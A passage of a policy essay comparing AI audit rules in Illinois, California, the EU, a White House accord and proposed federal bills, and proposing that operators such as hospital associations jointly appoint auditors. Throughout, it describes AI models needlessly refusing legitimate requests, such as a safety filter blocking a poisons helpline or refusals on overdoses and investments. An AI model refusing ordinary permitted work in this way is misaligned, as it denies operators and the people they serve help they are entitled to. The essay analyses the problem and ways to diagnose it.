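The auditor's main task is to check how the developer manages *catastrophic risk*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a chemical weapon. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The law firm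 Akerman points out that the Act doesn't, on its face, let Illinois decide which models or outputs are good or bad.

Most refusals that trouble operators therefore fall outside the audit, but two parts of the Act come close to covering them. One requires a developer to publish a report with each new model, listing the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on those uses. The auditor checks compliance with this duty too. A developer would most naturally list its usage policy, though an operator could argue that a topic the model always refuses is also a restriction on use.

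The other is the requirement to describe the developer's protections against catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to help with nerve agents and adds a filter, and the two together also block a poisons helpline. The auditor would examine both of the layers the helpline wants to know about, but would check whether they stop enough dangerous requests, not whether they also block legitimate ones. The helpline could learn from the published framework that a filter exists, unless the developer had redacted that passage for safety.

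The Act gives the auditor legal access to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, which is better than access that depends on the developer's goodwill. However, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which makes the audit harder to check later.

Its rules on independence bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar payment that depends on the results, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest and its methods, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of these models, but nobody has to test it on planted behaviours.

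Operators can read only part of the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it where it safely can. Neither operators nor the state have a right to the full version. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An operator that finds the public report misleading can therefore complain but can't sue under the Act.

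The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risks to requiring them to show that their procedures work. That shift would help operators only if it covers the procedures that affect them.

### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to be audited. Under AB 1405, the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A bank that only wants to know why its assistant won't discuss investments could still hire an auditor who isn't registered.

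The independence rules apply to people as well as firms. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, which would exclude a prompt consultancy from auditing a system prompt it wrote. They also can't negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. Anyone who had a material role at the company in the matter under audit can't take part for 12 months after leaving.

An auditor must also submit its operating procedure, including the basis for any claims about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of its methods. The state will publish the procedure, except for any trade secrets. This is the closest the rules come to requiring a detection rate. An auditor that claims to find 95% of hidden constraints would have to explain where the figure came from. An auditor can avoid this by making no such claim, and an operator comparing auditors might not notice that one has given no detection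 rate.

The audit report goes to the audited organisation, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. If the developer is audited, the operator sees the report only if the developer shares it. The report must list anything the auditor could not assess and any gaps in the auditor's access, so an operator that sees it can tell how much the audit left out.

At a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce called it premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors' quality, according to Citizen Portal. The objection is sound because a register can make a weak auditor look approved. The legislature partly addressed it by delaying the start to 2029 and requiring a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Whether anyone will have agreed on standards by then is uncertain.

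The second law, SB 813, might help produce them. By 2028 the state must develop criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the state may later suspend or end a designation. A designated auditor can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

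Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the law, describes the scheme as voluntary. The scheme is broader than the Illinois Act because it isn't limited to catastrophes, so a designated auditor could examine refusals if someone asked. The auditor must report its methods and funding to the state each year but doesn't have to report what it found at particular companies, so operators would have to get those findings by contract.

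The state may also consult companies that deploy AI systems while it writes the criteria. These operators could ask for tests with planted models, including some that refuse because of a filter or a hidden prompt, so that a designation would be evidence that an auditor can tell these causes apart.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check the developer's compliance if the documents it has requested don't settle the question. It can appoint independent experts of its choosing and demand access to the model, including the source code, even if the developer is unwilling to cooperate.

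The Commission's remit is also closer to an operator's needs than the Illinois auditor's. It can check whether developers have met their duty to give firms that build on a model an adequate account of its limitations. If a developer left a persistent refusal out of that account, a medical software company using the model could argue that the developer had broken the law. Article 89 lets such companies complain to the Commission.

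A complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to inspect the model, though, and the Commission would have to weigh a single refusal against the gravest risks when deciding what to investigate. The company that complained also has no right to the technical findings, and the Commission must protect the developer's trade secrets. An operator might learn that the developer had to correct its documentation but not see the tests that led to the correction.

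### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

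The accord's stated purpose is broad enough to include an operator's problem. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to ensure that the companies' technology "behaves as intended" and that they promptly resolve any issues. But the outside auditor assesses controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both meet their commitments and produce results that nobody can compare.

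The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four steps includes showing them to customers. An operator could still ask its supplier whether the auditor looked at needless refusals, and a company that has promised outside checks would find it a little awkward not to answer.

The rules and commitments compare as follows.

| Rule or commitment | Who appoints the auditor | Does it cover limits on operators? | What an operator can see |
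|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Mostly not, except for published restrictions on use and protections against catastrophe | A summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | Only where compliance with state law is at stake | The auditor's registration, and the report if the operator is the one audited |
| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an audit | It could | The criteria for auditors, but no findings |
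| EU AI Act | The Commission | Partly, through the duty to describe limitations | No right to the findings |
| White House accord | The developer | Mainly safety controls | Nothing guaranteed |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | Mainly risks, incidents and safety practices | Whatever METR publishes |

### Possible changes in Congress

A federal law could replace some of this. The most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026 and would apply to developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold that Illinois uses. As introduced, it would stop states from creating new duties for developers in three areas, including outside auditing. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would keep state laws that protect people more than the bill does. The full text hadn't appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's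 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Another proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The government could check an auditor's competence before granting a licence, whereas Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't license them. Developers would still hire the auditors, so an auditor would still depend on the company it examined for future work.

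Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) reported on the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may move faster. For now, a developer should plan on an Illinois audit in 2028. The Act would let it comply through a federal law instead if Congress passes one with equally strict audits.

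### An auditor chosen by operators

None of these arrangements both lets operators choose the auditor and gives that auditor a legal right to access the model. Illinois grants auditors access but lets the developer choose them. A large buyer can name its own auditor in a contract, but a small clinic lacks the leverage to do this. Operators could do better by acting together, with help from a legislature.

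If 200 hospitals use the same snapshot of a model and belong to the same association, the association could appoint one auditor for all of them.

1. Each hospital sends the association its unexplained refusals, with patients' details removed, and the system prompt in use at the time.
2. The auditor picks the refusals that affect the most patients.
3. The developer runs those prompts with its filters and hidden prompts off, and then on earlier checkpoints, while the auditor watches and chooses the settings.
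4. The auditor tells the hospitals which layer caused each refusal and whether a system prompt can change it.

The first step would be useful even without special access. The 200 hospitals have probably written 200 different system prompts, so comparing the model's behaviour across them would serve as a rough version of the configuration grid. If the model refuses to discuss overdoses at 190 of them, no single hospital's prompt is likely to be the cause. If it refuses at only 12, the auditor can look for what those 12 prompts have in common. The comparison would not show whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter, so the third step needs the developer.

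Sharing the work would also make it affordable. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their lightest audit at $300,000 to $600,000, which would be $1,500 to $3,000 each if 200 hospitals split it evenly.

An auditor chosen by operators would also be biased. Hospitals want fewer refusals, and their association might rehire an auditor who tends to call refusals accidental. The damage would be limited, because the auditor only identifies the cause and the developer decides whether to change anything. A law could limit it further by requiring that the auditor be drawn at random from a short list approved by the operators and paid a flat fee from a common fund. The Illinois Act already allows the state to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its scheme. A similar fee could pay for audits, so that neither developers nor operators would pay the auditor directly.

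Developers would object that the findings could help attackers, which is true for subjects such as nerve agents. The auditor could share findings on those subjects only with vetted operators, as with refusal codes, and share findings on ordinary subjects such as insulin or investments with everyone.

A smaller reform would be to require the auditor under the Illinois Act to examine, say, 50 refusals submitted by operators each year. The auditor would already be working inside the company with a legal right to see what it needs, so the extra cost should be modest. Operators would choose which refusals to submit, although the developer would still choose the auditor.

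States could also require audits as customers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not affect state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So even if Congress barred new audit duties, a state buying an AI model for its public hospitals could require in the contract that an auditor chosen by the hospitals be allowed to test the model with its filters off.
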